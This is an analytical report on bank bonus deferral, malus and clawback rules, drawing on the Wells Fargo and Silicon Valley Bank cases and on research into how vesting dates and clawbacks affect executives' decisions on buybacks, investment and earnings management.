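PRA staff looked at events that had led banks to cut at least some employees' pay through malus, and found that in 80% of them no senior manager's pay was affected. This figure doesn't show how many senior managers were at fault, but it suggests that the chance of the firm acting, a term in the expected-penalty formula, may be lower for the managers who oversee a risk than for the staff who take it.

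### Wells Fargo's unauthorised accounts

At the American bank Wells Fargo, managers knew about the misconduct long before the public did. Branch staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts and credit cards that customers had not asked for. In an April 2017 report on their investigation, the bank's independent directors traced internal concerns about sales practices back to 2002. In December 2013, the Los Angeles Times described the pressure on staff. Federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles announced penalties of $185 million in September 2016.

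Wells Fargo's board used both malus and clawback. In September 2016 the chief executive, John Stumpf, gave up about $41 million of shares that had not vested, and Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network, lost about $19 million. In April 2017 the board took back about $28 million more that Stumpf had received in March 2016 from a 2013 share award. It also cancelled about $47 million of Tolstedt's stock options. These sums were large for clawback, but they came from awards that were unvested, unexercised or recently paid, although the misconduct had begun more than a decade earlier.

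This delay seems unlikely to have been incidental, because customers could notice an unwanted account as soon as a statement or fee arrived. The directors found that leaders of the branch business had resisted outside scrutiny and played down the problem. In 2023 Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a government examination of the bank.

Wells Fargo is the closest of these cases to deliberate timing, because concealment can delay the discovery of a harm until after a deferral or clawback period ends. But people who hide misconduct may be trying to keep their jobs or avoid prosecution, and may never think about a vesting date. Sales targets clearly favoured staff who were willing to cheat. This differs from the selection described earlier because their advantage came from managers tolerating the misconduct, not from how slowly it surfaced.

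### Silicon Valley Bank, a fast failure

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which held deposits for many technology startups, put much of its money into long-term government bonds and mortgage-backed securities. When interest rates rose, these investments lost value because newly issued bonds paid more. The losses of at least $4.52 billion set off a bank run (Stempel, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*, 2026). California's bank regulator closed SVB on 10 March 2023 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, took over.

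American interest rates had started rising only a year earlier, so this risk surfaced much faster than the faults in PPI. There were also warnings. Law360's *Ex-SVB Exec Concedes 'Excessive Risks' As FDIC Trial Opens* reports that SVB's former chief financial officer acknowledged in court that, by the bank's own definition, it had been taking sustained "excessive risks" months before the collapse. The former head of investments testified that the chief financial officer had pressed for riskier, higher-yielding assets (Law360, *Ex-SVB Exec Recounts Pressure For 'More Yield' At FDIC Trial*).

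Silicon Valley Bank's former chief executive, Gregory Becker, acknowledged receiving multimillion-dollar payouts and selling nearly $30 million of shares while regulators were downgrading the bank's risk management, according to Law360's *SVB's CEO Was Paid Millions As Risk Rating Slid, Judge Told*. If the British rules had applied, a bonus awarded in early 2022 would have been subject to clawback until early 2029.

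The FDIC has instead tried to recover money in court. In January 2025 it sued six former officers, including Becker, and 11 former directors. It accuses them of relying too heavily on long-term bonds without protection against rising rates, and of paying the parent company a "grossly imprudent" dividend of $294 million in December 2022, according to Claims Journal's *FDIC Sues 17 Former Silicon Valley Bank Executives, Directors Over Collapse* (2025). In an earlier court filing against the parent, the FDIC had also complained that the bank ended some of its protection against rate changes, according to bankregblog's *FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors*. A judge allowed the suit against the 17 to go ahead in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank’s Failure* (2025). It was still pending at the end of August 2026,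 almost three and a half years after the collapse.

A judge did decide a related case that month, in which the bank's former parent had claimed $1.71 billion from the FDIC. After a 12-day trial, Judge Beth Labson Freeman rejected the claim because the parent was responsible for its officers' investment decisions. She found that the chief financial officer, the treasurer and others had been negligent, with encouragement from the board. But the trust that took over the parent's claims loses the $1.71 billion, and the ruling does not take back any of the officers' pay.

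The bank failed quickly, but the two sides still disputed who was at fault. The parent argued that regulators were using hindsight to criticise decisions that had been reasonable at the time, while the FDIC said the executives had "gambled" with depositors' money (Sanneh, *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits*, 2026). Liability depends heavily on the legal standard. Freeman ruled in February 2026 that the court could judge the officers by ordinary negligence, though California law gives directors more protection (Bloomberg Tax, *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield*, 2026). In the suit against the 17, the FDIC alleges gross negligence, which is harder to prove.

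Even a four-year clawback window would have covered SVB's failure, so none of the three explanations for late harm fits it. Becker's share sales do not show deliberate timing. He could not choose the day depositors would panic, and people sell shares for many reasons besides expecting a collapse. But by selling, he turned part of his pay into cash before the shares lost their value, as Bear Stearns and Lehman executives had done. The FDIC would have gained little from a longer clawback period and more from a right to recover pay without first proving negligence in court.

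## What executives do before shares vest and after a clawback is adopted

The bank cases involve a few executives, one financial crisis and some scandals, so they cannot show whether a known date changes what people do. American companies outside banking provide much more evidence. Their chief executives' shares and options vest on thousands of different dates, and hundreds of companies adopted clawbacks in different years. Researchers have found signs that when shares are about to vest, some executives favour decisions that raise the share price now and lower it later. After a company adopts a clawback, some seem to switch to ways of raising profit that it does not cover.

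### Why researchers use vesting dates

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) compares companies' decisions with the value of the shares and options their executives have due to vest, whether or not the executives sell them. Comparing decisions with actual sales would be misleading, because a chief executive who learns that demand is about to fall may both sell shares and cut research spending, and the sale would then look like the reason for the cut. Vesting dates avoid this problem because boards usually set them several years ahead, when they can hardly know the company's prospects in a particular quarter.

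Vesting does lead to selling. Executives with much of their wealth in one company want to spread their risk, but many have to keep a minimum number of vested shares. Newly vested shares let them sell some without going below it. In data for 2006–2010, chief executives sold about $140,000 more shares in a quarter, or 16% of the average, when the value due to vest was one standard deviation higher. (A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies.)

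This method works less well for awards that vest only when the company reaches a profit target, because a spending cut might then cause the vesting. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen repeated their analysis without performance-based awards and found similar results.

### Buybacks and acquisitions

An executive who is about to sell shares can raise the share price with the company's money, either by having the company buy back its own shares or by announcing an acquisition that investors like. A buyback benefits the remaining shareholders if the shares were underpriced. It hurts them if the shares were overpriced or if the company gave up better investments to pay for it.

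Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, examined both in about 280,000 company-months between 2006 and 2015. They controlled for the chief executive's other pay and for the company's size, debt, profitability and recent share returns. The table gives their main results, with share returns measured relative to the whole stock market.

| Outcome | Usual level | Change when vesting equity is one standard deviation higher |
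|---|---|---|
| Company buys back shares in a given month | 24.5% | +1.2 points |
| Company announces an acquisition in a given month | 5.7% | +0.2 points |
| Share return in the three years after a buyback | – | −0.44, −0.44 and −0.19 points |
| Share return in the two years after an acquisition | – | −0.25 and −0.24 points |
| Part of the acquisition price written off within four years | 15.07% | +0.38 points |

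These effects are modest. If vesting equity were always one standard deviation higher, a company would buy back shares in about one extra month every seven years and announce one extra acquisition about every 40 years. The lower returns after a buyback show how poor a purchase the shares were, not the full damage to the company. If returns on a $20 million buyback are 1.07 percentage points lower over three years, the company overpaid by about $214,000. The cost would be higher if it had cancelled a valuable project to fund the buyback.

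Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with chief executives buying back shares because they think them cheap. If they were right, returns should have been higher afterwards. Chief executives with shares vesting that month also sold more of their own shares after a buyback announcement, an average of 0.008% of the company in the two days after it, compared with 0.003% in the two days before.

Another possibility is that shares tend to vest in busy months. Many awards vest on the anniversary of the grant, and a board may approve pay, buybacks and acquisitions at the same time each year. To check this, Edmans, Fang and Huang dropped every month in which nothing vested, which removed over 85% of their observations. The link with buybacks remained, as did the link with acquisitions in two of three versions of the test.

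The evidence that the acquisitions turn out badly is weaker. Edmans, Fang and Huang compared buyers' returns with those of the market, the industry and similar companies in each of the next four years. All 12 estimates are negative, but only five are statistically significant. They also looked at goodwill, the part of an acquisition's price that exceeds the value of the assets accountants can identify. A company has to write down goodwill if the business it bought proves less valuable than it assumed. Write-downs were larger after acquisitions that coincided with more vesting, which suggests that some of these buyers paid too much.

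One example is the software company Bazaarvoice, which bought its main competitor, PowerReviews, in June 2012. Bazaarvoice's share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of shares. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice sued on competition grounds. Bazaarvoice had to sell PowerReviews, and Bazaarvoice's share price fell below $7. Executives had written internally that the purchase would leave them with "literally, no other competitors", so they had some reason to expect a lawsuit. But the example does not establish that a vesting date prompted the deal.

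Chief executives gain little from any one of these decisions. Edmans, Fang and Huang estimate an average gain of about $58,000 from the price rise after a buyback announcement and $29,000 after an acquisition. These gains, which carry no risk of prosecution, are similar to the median of about $37,000 (in 2011 prices) that one study found for illegal insider trading in the 1980s.

Executives can also raise the share price by choosing when to publish news, which does the company little harm. Edmans, Fang and Huang cite a 2018 study that found chief executives moved news into the months when their shares vested and out of the months on either side.

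Vesting still predicts buybacks and acquisitions when researchers compare the same chief executive in different months, which selection does not easily explain. Deliberate timing fits better, though perhaps in a mild form. The executive knows the vesting date and has some control over when the company acts, but need not intend any later harm. An executive about to sell shares may just be easier to persuade that a buyback is a good idea.

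### Cuts to investment

Companies can also raise short-term profit by investing less. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that investment in research and equipment grew more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's equity was vesting. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity was associated with a reduction of about $1.8 million a year at a company with the median $856 million of assets. In the same quarters, analysts raised their profit forecasts and companies were more likely to issue optimistic guidance. Chief executives tended to sell shares just after the guidance came out.

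Lower investment may not be harmful. Some chief executives invest too much because they like running a large company, and the prospect of selling shares may make them more careful. Boards might also have scheduled vesting for periods when they expected fewer good investments.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen tested both explanations and found little support for them. The results held for awards granted at least two years earlier, when boards would have had to predict the company's opportunities in a particular quarter long in advance. Operating costs and sales growth did not improve, as they might have if companies were becoming more efficient. The effect was generally weaker at companies with large shareholders, who have reason to look beyond current profit, and under younger chief executives, who have longer careers to protect. These tests are indirect, since nobody can observe what the abandoned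 projects would have earned.

*Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, by Ladika and Sautner, studies a rule change that led companies to bring vesting dates forward. In 2004, American accounting rule-makers adopted FAS 123-R, which required companies to count the cost of options against profit. The rule also covered options granted earlier that had not yet vested. Companies could avoid the charge for these older options by letting them vest before the rule took effect, and 723 did so. Their chief executives' incentives from unvested equity fell by 78%.

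The rule applied from a company's first financial year starting after 15 June 2005. Companies whose financial years ended between June and December therefore had to comply earlier than those whose years ended between January and May. As a result, the first group was more likely to bring vesting forward in 2005 and the second in 2006, although the two groups were otherwise very similar.

Ladika and Sautner found that when companies brought vesting forward, they cut investment, by $14 million at the median company. Profits and share prices then rose for a while. Over the next year the chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received.

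This is the best evidence that vesting dates affect decisions, because the dates changed for a reason that had little to do with the companies' prospects, and investment changed with them. The test resembles the earlier rule-change test for deliberate timing, but it detects a change in executives' decisions and does not track the harm. It would take a longer study to find out how much profit the companies lost by investing less.

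### Later vesting dates

Making chief executives wait longer for their shares only postpones the same temptation if the shares still vest while they are in office. Edmans, Fang and Huang suggest that some shares should vest only after the executive has left. They also suggest spreading large awards over several dates in the year, checking decisions more carefully when a lot of equity is about to vest, and banning chief executives from selling for a short time after a buyback.

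In *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*, Laux (2011) uses a model to show that long vesting periods can even encourage short-term decisions if executives lose their unvested shares when they are dismissed. A chief executive with $5 million of unvested shares may cut research to keep this year's profit up and avoid dismissal, while one whose shares have all vested would lose less if dismissed. Executives who wait longer also bear more risk from events they cannot control, so they may demand higher pay or avoid risky projects that would be good for the company.

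### Two ways to reach a profit target

Which decisions a clawback affects depends on what triggers it. Before regulators required clawbacks, many American companies adopted them voluntarily. These voluntary clawbacks usually let the board recover pay if the company had to correct its accounts and someone had committed misconduct.

Suppose a chief executive will receive a $1 million bonus if profit reaches $100 million, but the company is heading for $97 million. The chief executive could make up the missing $3 million by assuming that more customers will pay their debts, or by cancelling $3 million of research. If the company later corrects its estimate of bad debts, the board may be able to recover the bonus. But if the chief executive cancelled the research, the company did spend $3 million less, and its accounts contain no error to correct. Researchers call changing the estimates accruals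 management, and changing the business real earnings management.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, tested whether clawbacks lead executives to switch between these two kinds of earnings management. They studied non-financial companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. The number of these companies with a clawback rose from 19 in 2005 to 444 by 2009. They used each company's size, growth, debt, profitability, past corrections of its accounts and other characteristics to estimate how likely it was to adopt a clawback. They then paired adopters with non-adopters that had been about equally likely to adopt one.

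This left 236 pairs. Chan and colleagues compared how much each adopter changed after adoption with how much the non-adopters changed over the same period. This comparison removes the effects of permanent differences between companies and of trends that affected both groups.

Researchers had to infer manipulation because executives do not report it. They predicted each company's accruals and spending from its assets, sales and industry, and treated the unexplained part as a sign of manipulation. Under this method, a company that cuts research spending for a good reason looks the same as one that cuts it to reach a profit target.

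Accounting manipulation seemed to fall after companies adopted clawbacks. Unexplained accruals that raised profit fell by 2% of total assets at adopters, relative to non-adopters. But unexplained spending on research, advertising and administration also fell, by 2.4% of assets. Operating cash flow fell by 1.4%, perhaps because adopters offered discounts or easy credit to increase sales. Adopters did not seem to overproduce goods, which can raise reported profit by spreading factory costs over more units.

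When Chan and colleagues added the accounting and real measures together, the total rose by 2.6% of assets. An increase this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time even if clawbacks had no effect (p = 0.064). The evidence was weaker after they controlled for differences in executives' pay (p = 0.117).

About 58% of companies that adopted clawbacks switched from accruals management to real earnings management, compared with 30% of those that did not. The switch occurred mainly at companies that investors expected to grow quickly or that had many short-term shareholders. Executives at such companies face more pressure to meet profit targets, because missing one can cause a sharp fall in the share price.

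The switch seems to have raised profit only temporarily. Among adopters that increased real earnings management, return on assets (profit as a share of assets) rose by 1.9 percentage points in the year of adoption, relative to non-adopters. It fell by a similar amount over the next three years. Share returns also rose and then fell, though the fall narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

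Even if the gain was temporary, that would not prove lasting damage. A company that skipped one year's advertising and then resumed it could show the same rise and fall. Researchers would need to show that profitability ended up lower than it would have been without the cuts. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that clawbacks had become common too recently for some tests of later performance.

### From research to equipment

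Some of the money companies saved on research may have gone into other investments. American accounting rules generally require companies to subtract research spending from profit immediately, but let them spread the cost of equipment over the years they use it. If a company moves $10 million from research to a machine that will last ten years, this year's profit rises by about $9 million, even though it spends the same amount.

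Biddle, Chan and Joo (2024), in *Clawback adoptions, managerial compensation incentives, capital investment mix and efficiency*, compared spending at 136 companies that adopted clawbacks and 107 similar companies that did not, all of which regularly spent money on research. After adoption, research spending fell by 0.49% of assets, or about a sixth of the median company's research budget. Capital spending, such as on buildings and equipment, rose by 0.41% of assets, and the total of the two did not change significantly.

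The shift from research to capital spending appeared only at companies where performance determined a large part of the chief executive's pay. Research spending at these companies fell by 1.09% of assets, and capital spending rose by 0.83%. Their research spending also became less effective at generating later revenue, which suggests that some of the cancelled projects were worthwhile. When Biddle and colleagues repeated the analysis with false adoption dates two or three years before the real ones, they found no shift, so it was probably not part of an existing trend.

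Biddle and colleagues report that some other researchers instead found lower capital spending after adoption and no significant change in research, and attributed this to greater caution. Differences in the samples may explain part of the disagreement, because Biddle and colleagues chose companies that regularly invest in research, mostly manufacturers. There is reasonable evidence that clawbacks affect investment, but it is less clear which kinds rise or fall.

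### Escaping the trigger and outlasting the window

An executive who cuts research to reach a profit target keeps the bonus even if the cut becomes known the next day, because cutting research doesn't trigger a clawback. The PPI manager, by contrast, would have kept the 2001 bonus because the clawback period would have ended before the harm surfaced.

The two problems need different remedies. In the example of the $1 million bonus, suppose there is a 20% chance that the company corrects its bad-debt estimate while clawback is still possible, and that the board always recovers the bonus in that case. The chief executive's expected loss from changing the estimate is then $200,000. A longer clawback period might raise the chance to 30% and the expected loss to $300,000. The expected loss from cancelling research would stay at zero, so cancelling research would become more attractive by comparison.

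| Decision | Why the executive keeps the bonus | What would put the bonus at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Selling unsuitable PPI in 2000 | Redress began after a seven-year clawback would have ended | A longer window |
| Cutting research to reach a profit target | The accounts contain no error | A broader trigger |
| Approving a sound property loan that fails nine years later because prices fall | The clawback has ended, and the banker did nothing wrong | Both |

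If a broader clawback trigger let boards recover bonuses whenever research spending fell, executives would be reluctant to end failing projects. Paying executives in shares partly avoids this problem. If investors realise that a research cut has damaged the company, the share price falls and the executive loses money without anyone having to prove an error or misconduct. But executives who have already sold their shares avoid that loss, so their behaviour around vesting dates matters.

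### Fewer corrections, and who adopts clawbacks

Clawbacks may still make companies' accounts more reliable, as intended. *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior* (Chan and colleagues, 2012) found that companies corrected their accounts less often after adopting clawbacks, relative to companies without them. Investors reacted more strongly to adopters' profit announcements, which suggests they trusted the figures more. Auditors charged lower fees and finished their reports sooner.

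Corrections may also have fallen because fewer errors were found or admitted. Denis (2012), cited in Chan and colleagues' later study, points out that managers may avoid correcting errors because a correction would trigger the clawback. Auditors may also search less carefully if they assume that the clawback has made the accounts more reliable. In either case, clawbacks would lengthen the discovery lag, and some errors might surface only after the window had closed. But the 2015 study also found less accruals management, using a measure that does not depend on the company admitting a mistake, which makes it more likely that at least part of the improvement was real.

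Findings on risk are also mixed. Biddle and colleagues cite Chen and Vann (2017), who found less excessive investment and steadier profits after companies adopted clawbacks. They also cite Bao and colleagues (2018), who found that adopters' share prices became more likely to crash, especially at companies with more real earnings management. Both findings could be true, because steady profits can coexist with a higher risk of a crash, as they did at the fund that sold disaster insurance. However, these studies do not show that adopters took on that kind of risk.

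All of these comparisons depend on which companies choose to adopt clawbacks. In the data Chan and colleagues used for matching, adopters were larger, more complex and more likely to have corrected their accounts in the past. A company that has just corrected its accounts will probably need fewer corrections for a while, with or without a clawback.

Matching companies on their past corrections reduces this problem, but researchers cannot match on what they have not measured, such as a new finance chief's determination to be more careful. Chan and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured factor would have to change the odds of adoption more than fourfold to overturn their finding that adopters switched to real earnings management. Biddle and colleagues found similar results at companies that kept the same chief executive throughout, so a change of chief executive probably does not explain the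 shift from research to equipment.

Companies may also adopt a clawback without intending to use it. An earlier draft of the Biddle paper, *Do Clawback Adoptions Influence Capital Investments?*, cites three studies finding that companies rarely enforced clawbacks, even after correcting their accounts. A rarely used clawback can still deter executives who are unsure whether the board will act, but the effect may fade as they learn that boards usually don't.

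Since late 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to have clawbacks that apply when accounts are corrected, even if the executive was not at fault. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued the underlying rule in 2022, it accepted that clawbacks might distort investment decisions. The studies of voluntary clawbacks may not predict the rule's effects well. Executives who can lose a bonus over an honest mistake have more reason to raise profits by cutting spending instead of relying on accounting judgements. But boards that never wanted a clawback may be less willing to look for errors.

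The rule also makes the effects harder to study, because researchers can no longer compare listed companies with and without clawbacks. They could instead compare companies that already had strict clawbacks with companies that adopted them only because of the rule. If mandatory clawbacks cause executives to cut research, research spending should have fallen more at the companies that the rule forced to change.

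## How long the rules hold pay at risk, and how long problems take to surface

The American clawback rule for listed companies covers the previous three years of bonuses. Large British banks must be able to recover most bonuses paid to senior staff for at least seven years, and until 2025 they also had to hold back part of a top manager's bonus for that long. British regulators have published a few figures on how long problems stay hidden.

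### From three years to seven, then down to four

British regulators first set the minimum deferral period at three years. The PRA and FCA cite a 2012 Bank of England report which noted that business cycles typically lasted five to seven years and credit cycles eight to thirty. A banker's deferred pay could therefore easily vest before a downturn had tested the loans.

In June 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, an inquiry by members of both houses of Parliament, wanted regulators to make banks defer a substantial part of pay for much longer, up to ten years. It thought no single longer period would suit every job. *Delay bankers’ bonuses for ten years* (Hartley, 2013) quotes the commission's complaint about "bonuses awarded and paid before the long-term consequences become apparent".

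From the 2016 performance year, the PRA required banks to defer the bonuses of senior managers, who hold the top posts that the PRA oversees, for at least seven years, with none of the deferred pay vesting in the first three. The minimum was five years for risk managers, and the 2017 PRA Rulebook still allowed three for ordinary material risk takers. EU law raised the three-year minimum to four at the end of 2020, shortly before it ceased to apply in Britain.

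In November 2024 the regulators proposed cutting the minimum deferral period for senior managers from seven years to five. The final rules, published in October 2025, cut it to four, the same as for everyone else. They also let senior managers' pay start vesting after one year and lowered the share of pay that banks must defer.

The combined effect is large for a senior manager with a £1 million bonus at a bank that applies only the minimums. Under the old rules, the bank deferred £600,000 and released it in five yearly parts, starting on the third anniversary of the award. Under the new rules, it defers 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, a total of £468,000, and releases a quarter of that each year.

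| Years since the award | Unvested under the old rules | Unvested under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| 1 | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| 2 | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| 3 | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 | £360,000 | £0 |
| 5 | £240,000 | £0 |
| 6 | £120,000 | £0 |
| 7 | £0 | £0 |

Averaged over the seven years, the bank could use malus on about £429,000 under the old rules, but can use it on only about £167,000 under the new ones. If a failure is discovered four and a half years after the award, the bank now has to ask for money back, whereas under the old rules it could still have withheld £360,000.

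Banks may also apply the shorter periods to bonuses they have already awarded. The regulators had not planned to allow this, but three of the twenty organisations that responded to the consultation asked for it, and the law firm A&O Shearman called it a significant part of the final rules. A senior manager who was waiting until 2030 for the last of a 2023 bonus may therefore get it years earlier. Early payment reduces what the bank can withhold if a decision taken in 2022 turns out badly, and it comes too late to make anyone more careful about that decision.

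### Five, seven or ten years of clawback

Under the current PRA Rulebook, the British clawback period can be five, seven or ten years, depending on the person. The law firm Stephenson Harwood gives it as five or seven years, while Markets Media, reporting on the 2015 rules, gives seven years with a possible extension to ten.

Whether clawback lasts five years or seven depends on pay, not seniority. The minimum is seven years from the award for any material risk taker who earns more than £660,000 in total, or whose bonus is more than 33% of total pay. Someone with a salary of £400,000 and a bonus of £250,000 is subject to the seven-year minimum because the bonus is 38% of the total.

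Someone with a salary of £450,000 and a bonus of £200,000 falls below both limits, so the bank does not have to defer any of the bonus. If it pays the whole bonus at once, the legal minimum clawback period is one year, which neither summary mentions. Any part it chooses to defer stays open to clawback for at least five years. The regulators estimated in 2024 that their new pay limit would release about 29% of the material risk takers in their sample from deferral and some other rules, up from 21%. Small banks are exempt from the clawback rules altogether.

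The PRA's *Clawback* (2014) proposed extending the seven-year clawback period for senior managers to as long as ten years if an investigation was still open when the seven years ended. The rule that followed lets a bank extend the period only if it or a regulator has already begun an investigation and the bank notifies the manager within the original seven years. The extension allows more time to finish an investigation, but if nobody suspects a problem until year eight, the manager still keeps the bonus.

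### The European and American rules

EU law also sets a minimum deferral period of four years, rising to five for the senior management of significant banks. British rules kept this five-year tier until 2025, as the earlier text of the PRA Rulebook shows. The reform brought Britain closer to other countries, as the regulators said, but the British minimum for the most senior people at the largest banks is now a year shorter than the EU's. Britain's clawback rules are stricter, since the EU directive does not set a number of years for clawback.

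| Rules | Minimum deferral | Reach of clawback | Trigger for clawback | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK banks | 4 years | 7 years from award for higher-paid risk takers | Misbehaviour, material error or failure of risk management | In force |
| EU banks | 4 years, or 5 for senior management of significant banks | No fixed number of years | Criteria set by the bank, including responsibility for significant losses | In force |
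| US listed companies | None | Bonuses for the 3 financial years before a restatement | Correction of a material accounting error | In force |
| US banks, section 956 proposal | 4 years at the largest institutions | 7 years from vesting | Misconduct causing significant harm, fraud or misrepresentation | Never adopted |

The American rule for listed companies counts backwards. British clawback runs forward from the award, but the American period starts from the point at which the company has to correct its accounts, and it covers the three financial years before that. The National Law Review described the same three-year reach when the rule was still a proposal. Suppose an executive earns a bonus on overstated profit for 2024. If the company has to correct its accounts in 2027, the rule reaches back to 2024 and the company must recover the excess. If the correction comes in 2028, the rule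 covers 2025 to 2027 and the executive keeps the 2024 bonus. (The company could still recover bonuses for those later years if the error had inflated their profits as well.)

Banks were supposed to get their own rule under Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the financial crisis. The section requires six agencies to act jointly against bonuses that encourage excessive risk at financial institutions with at least $1 billion of assets. The agencies proposed a rule in 2011, which drew more than 10,000 comments, and a different one in 2016, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2024). The 2016 version would have made the largest institutions defer senior executives' bonuses for four years and keep them open to clawback for seven years after vesting. A bonus could have stayed at risk for about eleven years, longer than under any rule in the table that is now in force.

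In May 2024, fourteen months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the FDIC and some of the other agencies proposed the 2016 text again. The Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not join them, and the FDIC chairman said the proposal could not advance unless every agency signed on (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The FDIC withdrew the proposal in March 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). By that September, the rule had moved to the long-term part of the SEC's agenda (The Advisors' Blog, *Reg Flex Agenda*, 2025). There is no sign that the agencies have revived it since.

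American executive pay may also become harder to study. On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed to reduce what listed companies must publish about it. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would focus disclosure on the chief executive and the chief financial officer. Bebchuk and colleagues needed the bonuses of the top five executives to calculate how much the Bear Stearns and Lehman teams had taken out. The existing requirements remain in force for now, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

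### How long problems stayed hidden at British banks

Large British banks send the regulators regular statements about their pay policies. PRA staff used the statements from 2018 to 2022 to estimate how long after a decision the harm was discovered. They found that 70% of the problems surfaced within four years, and fewer than half within three.

Together, these figures mean that more than a fifth of all the problems surfaced in the fourth year alone, which is odd. They don't fit the simplest assumption, that banks discover the same fraction of the still-hidden problems every year. A fraction of 26% would give the PRA's four-year figure, since 0.74⁴ is 0.30, but not the three-year one.

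| Years since the decision | Discovered at a constant 26% a year | Discovered in the PRA's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | Not published |
| 2 | 45% | Not published |
| 3 | 59% | Under 50% |
| 4 | 70% | 70% |

Of the problems still hidden after three years, more than 40% surfaced in the following year, compared with an average of less than 21% a year over the first three. A mix of risks that surface quickly and slowly does not explain the rise, because banks would find the quick ones first and the rate would fall over time. Unless the rise is an accident of a small sample, problems must become more likely to surface at around that age. Perhaps many loans come due then, or audits and staff changes bring old files to light. The PRA has not said how many events it counted.

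The choice of four years looks fairly sensible, because on the PRA's figures a three-year period would have ended just before the year in which, as far as we know, the most problems surfaced. One respondent to the consultation wanted a three-year minimum and suggested that most bad outcomes appear by then. Another sent data from a selected set of firms, where many had appeared within three years.

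But with a four-year deferral period, some of the 70% of problems surface after part of the deferred bonus has vested. In the example, only £117,000 of the £468,000 is still unvested during the fourth year after the award. The bank does get between a few months and just over a year of extra time, because the PRA counts from the decision and deferral starts at the award.

The 70% is probably too high as well, because the data leave out problems that nobody had discovered by 2022. Discoveries about very old decisions are unlikely to make up for these missing problems, because the data come from statements about pay, and a bank has little reason to list a problem too old to affect anyone's bonus. British clawback began only in 2015, and for bonuses awarded before that, a bank could do nothing once the pay had vested, which often took just three years. If 20 slow problems were missing for every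 100 in the data, the share discovered within four years would be 58%.

The figures also count events rather than money, so a minor breach of trading limits counts as much as a scandal like payment protection insurance. Nothing suggests that the costliest problems surface as fast as the rest. The PRA calls the results indicative because its staff had to match two reports and make assumptions where they did not fit.

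The share of problems that outlast the seven years of clawback is the most important number for anyone interested in late harm, but it is unknown. It depends on how quickly banks discover the 30% of problems still hidden after year four. If banks continued to discover 40% of the hidden problems each year, about 6% of the total would remain after seven years. At 26% a year about 12% would remain, and at 10% a year about 22%. Both published figures are compatible with all three rates. For the same reason, we can't tell how many problems surfaced in the fifth, sixth and seventh years, when senior managers' pay used to be open to malus and now is not.

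### Why a busy fourth year is not evidence of deliberate timing

Until the end of 2020, the minimum deferral period for ordinary material risk takers was three years. Discoveries seem to jump just after the three-year mark, which might raise the suspicion that the timing is deliberate.

The PRA's figures can't support this reading, though. They measure time from the decision, and two bankers whose pay vests on the same day may have made their decisions almost a year apart. With awards in March, a three-year deferral period ends 39 months after a decision taken in December but 50 months after one taken in January. Most three-year deferrals therefore end during the fourth year after the decision, and the total for that year mixes discoveries made before vesting with discoveries made after it. The figures also pool people with three, five and seven years of deferral. In addition, awards from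 2015 onwards were subject to clawback for seven years from the award, so a banker who hid a loss until the last shares vested could still have faced clawback for several more years.

The two percentages are not enough to distinguish between incidental lateness, selection and deliberate timing. A test would need the month of each discovery and the vesting dates of the people responsible. Researchers could then check whether any cluster of discoveries moved when senior managers' deferral period rose to seven years in 2016. The cut to four years would be a weaker test because banks could choose whether to apply it to old awards and the clawback period did not change.

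### The regulators' case for four years

The regulators accepted that some problems would surface after four years, but argued that this was tolerable and that longer deferral had drawbacks. Banks had told them that the seven-year rule made it hard to recruit senior people from abroad and from other sectors such as technology. Most of the countries they reviewed had shorter periods. There was also some evidence that banks had responded to longer deferral by paying more in salary, which malus cannot reduce.

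In the consultation, the PRA and FCA called it "crucial" to keep a longer deferral period for senior managers than for other staff, to link seniority with accountability. Eleven months later the PRA dropped the difference, saying that one period for everyone was simpler and that other rules already held senior managers to account. It published no new data with the change on problems discovered between years four and seven.

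For the 30% of problems that take longer than four years to surface, the regulators rely on frozen vesting during investigations, cuts to the person's other bonuses, and clawback.

A freeze works only if somebody has found enough to start an investigation before the pay vests. It would have helped in a case like Wells Fargo, where people complained for years before the bank acted. Cutting other bonuses works even if the problem is found after the pay vests, as long as the person still works at the bank or is still owed money by it.

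That leaves clawback, which covers problems found late and employees who have left. But it is harder to enforce than malus and does not cover bad results that were nobody's fault. For senior managers, the reform kept the window for misconduct at seven years but replaced malus with clawback for the last three. The window for bad results without fault now closes three years earlier.

Banks may defer pay for longer than the minimum, and the rulebook still requires them to take account of the business cycle. But a bank that kept a seven-year deferral while its competitors moved to four years would have the recruitment problem that the regulators wanted to solve, so probably few will.

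### Powers that banks rarely use on senior managers

The length of the window matters less if banks do not act on what they find. Under existing guidance, banks were already supposed to look beyond the direct culprits to the people who supervised them or should have known. The PRA found little evidence that they consistently did so, and 80% of malus cases did not affect senior managers' pay.

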